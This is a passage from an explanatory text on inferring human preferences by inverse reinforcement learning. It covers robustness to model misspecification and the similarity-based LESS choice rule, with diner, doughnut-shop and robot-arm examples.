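Suppose, for example, that there is no noise, so the diner always takes whichever option seems better at the time. If they are perfectly patient and always choose the healthy meal, the observer learns only that it is worth more than the doughnut, not how much more. Now suppose instead that the diner is a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, who orders the healthy meal in advance but takes the doughnut at the shop. With the delays used in the table, the advance order shows that the healthy meal is worth at least 1.75 times as much as the doughnut, and the lapse shows that it is worth at most 4 times as much. An observer who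 mistook the lapse for a considered choice would wrongly conclude that the diner values the doughnut more.

### How much error an estimate can stand

Nobody has an exact model of how people choose, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to only small errors in the estimate. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) analyze the effect of a wrong model, assuming unlimited data and no restrictions on the reward function. They call a model robust to an error if the inferred reward function is still equivalent to the true one, and they use two standards of equivalence.

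The weaker standard is that both reward functions make the same policies optimal. A softmax model with ordinary Q-values meets this standard if and only if the person takes every action some of the time and, in every state, takes the best actions most often. The shape of the noise doesn't matter. The diner fails the second condition outside the doughnut shop, choosing the worse option 80% of the time.

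The stricter standard requires both reward functions to rank all policies in the same order. The softmax model meets it only if the person follows the softmax rule, though the observer may have the wrong β. The same is true of the version with soft Q-values. A model that assumes perfect choices is not robust to any error, even by the weaker standard.

None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, except in trivial environments where actions don't affect the next state. For example, in the two towns from the previous section, an observer who assumes γ = 0.9 may settle on either the indifferent or the shaped rewards, but if γ is really 0.5, only the shaped rewards make moving to B the better choice.

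Skalse and Abate note that this result requires the optimal policies to be exactly the same, and that a nearly correct γ would presumably give nearly correct policies. But their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), shows that for a wide class of models, arbitrarily small errors in the policy, the discount factor or the transition probabilities are enough to remove any guarantee of an accurate answer.

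Hong and colleagues also start with a negative result, for actions that vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any data and any assumed model, they construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but for whom the estimate of θ is badly wrong. In their example, someone chooses a number between 0 and 1, and a higher θ makes higher numbers more rewarding. This person follows the assumed model exactly unless θ is almost 0. In that case, they are far more likely than under the model to pick a number in a tiny window containing the one the observer saw. The observation is therefore strong evidence that θ is almost 0, but if the number was 0.9, an observer using the assumed model will infer a very different value.

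Such a person is very contrived, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. They then prove a more encouraging result. Suppose that the log probability of every action is strongly concave in θ, meaning that it curves downwards by at least some amount c everywhere, for both the real person and the model. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between person and model

The error here is the difference between the estimate from the wrong model and the estimate the right model would give from the same data. The upper bound on this difference shrinks to zero as the model improves.

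The bound may be of little use for large errors. Suppose the diner's θ must lie between −2 and 2, and temptation lowers the log odds of the healthy meal by 2.38. The average divergence is then 0.31 and c is 0.012, so the theorem limits the error to about 7. The allowed range already limits it to 4, and the actual error is 1.13.

The two groups' results are compatible. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, including pairs that behaviour barely distinguishes. Between such pairs the log-likelihood is almost flat, so c is close to zero and the bound is useless. A model with a few well-identified parameters is much safer. But the diner's model has only one parameter, and its estimate still had the wrong sign because the diner's large bias made the error in the model large.

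Hong and colleagues tested several biases in simulations, including short-sightedness and overconfidence about controlling random events. Small errors in the model of the person came with small errors in the estimated reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad, and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then used mixtures of this imitation and a near-optimal player, in varying proportions, as the observer's model. The estimate of the pad's location was better when the mixture was closer to the human players.

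This is encouraging, but the reward had only one unknown, and the improved models moved straight towards the right answer. A researcher who adds one bias to the model and overlooks another can't be sure of getting closer to the right answer.

### Three doughnut shops

The softmax rule can also be wrong about people who have no bias. It treats near-duplicates as separate options, which is why McFadden's second bicycle took customers from the pony. Suppose a diner likes the café and doughnuts equally, and the street has one café and three identical doughnut shops. Softmax predicts that the diner will eat at the café 25% of the time. If they eat there half the time, the estimated difference in value between the café and a doughnut converges to log 3, or about 1.10, in the café's favor.

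Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose dividing each option's weight by its total similarity to all the options, itself included:

P(i) ∝ exp(value of i) / Σ similarity(i, j)

Each doughnut shop has a total similarity of 3 and the café has 1, so the three shops together count as one option and the prediction returns to 50%. Similarity can take any value from zero upwards, and it falls smoothly as the features of two options differ more. This suits choices such as how to move an arm, where the possible paths form a continuum.

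They tested the similarity rule on 77 people who chose a path around an obstacle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. A second group had three similar paths on the right, and 41% of them went left. For this group, softmax predicted 23% and the similarity rule predicted 47.5%. Although the group had only 37 people, its choices were enough to reject softmax (p < 0.05) but not the similarity rule (p = 0.4). Neither rule predicted that people would favour one of the three paths on the right.

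The rule an observer assumes also affects what they infer. If a person picks a path that resembles many others, an observer using softmax treats the choice as weak evidence, because many good alternatives compete with it. If the path is unusual, the observer draws too strong a conclusion. In simulations, the similarity rule and softmax each recovered the true preferences better than the other when the simulated people followed that rule.

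Bobu and colleagues then had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for instance to keep the mug away from a laptop. Nobody can list every path an arm could take, so the program compares the person's path with a random sample of alternatives. In the laptop task, with samples of 100 paths or fewer, inferences from single demonstrations depended less on the sample under the similarity rule than under the other rule. With 300 or more, the two rules were about equally stable.

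The new rule also has to assume what counts as similar. Bobu and colleagues set the scale for similarity from how the options are spread out, without looking at anyone's choices. A diner who thinks one branch makes much better doughnuts than the others sees more than two kinds of lunch on that street, so an observer who groups the three branches together will misread that diner.
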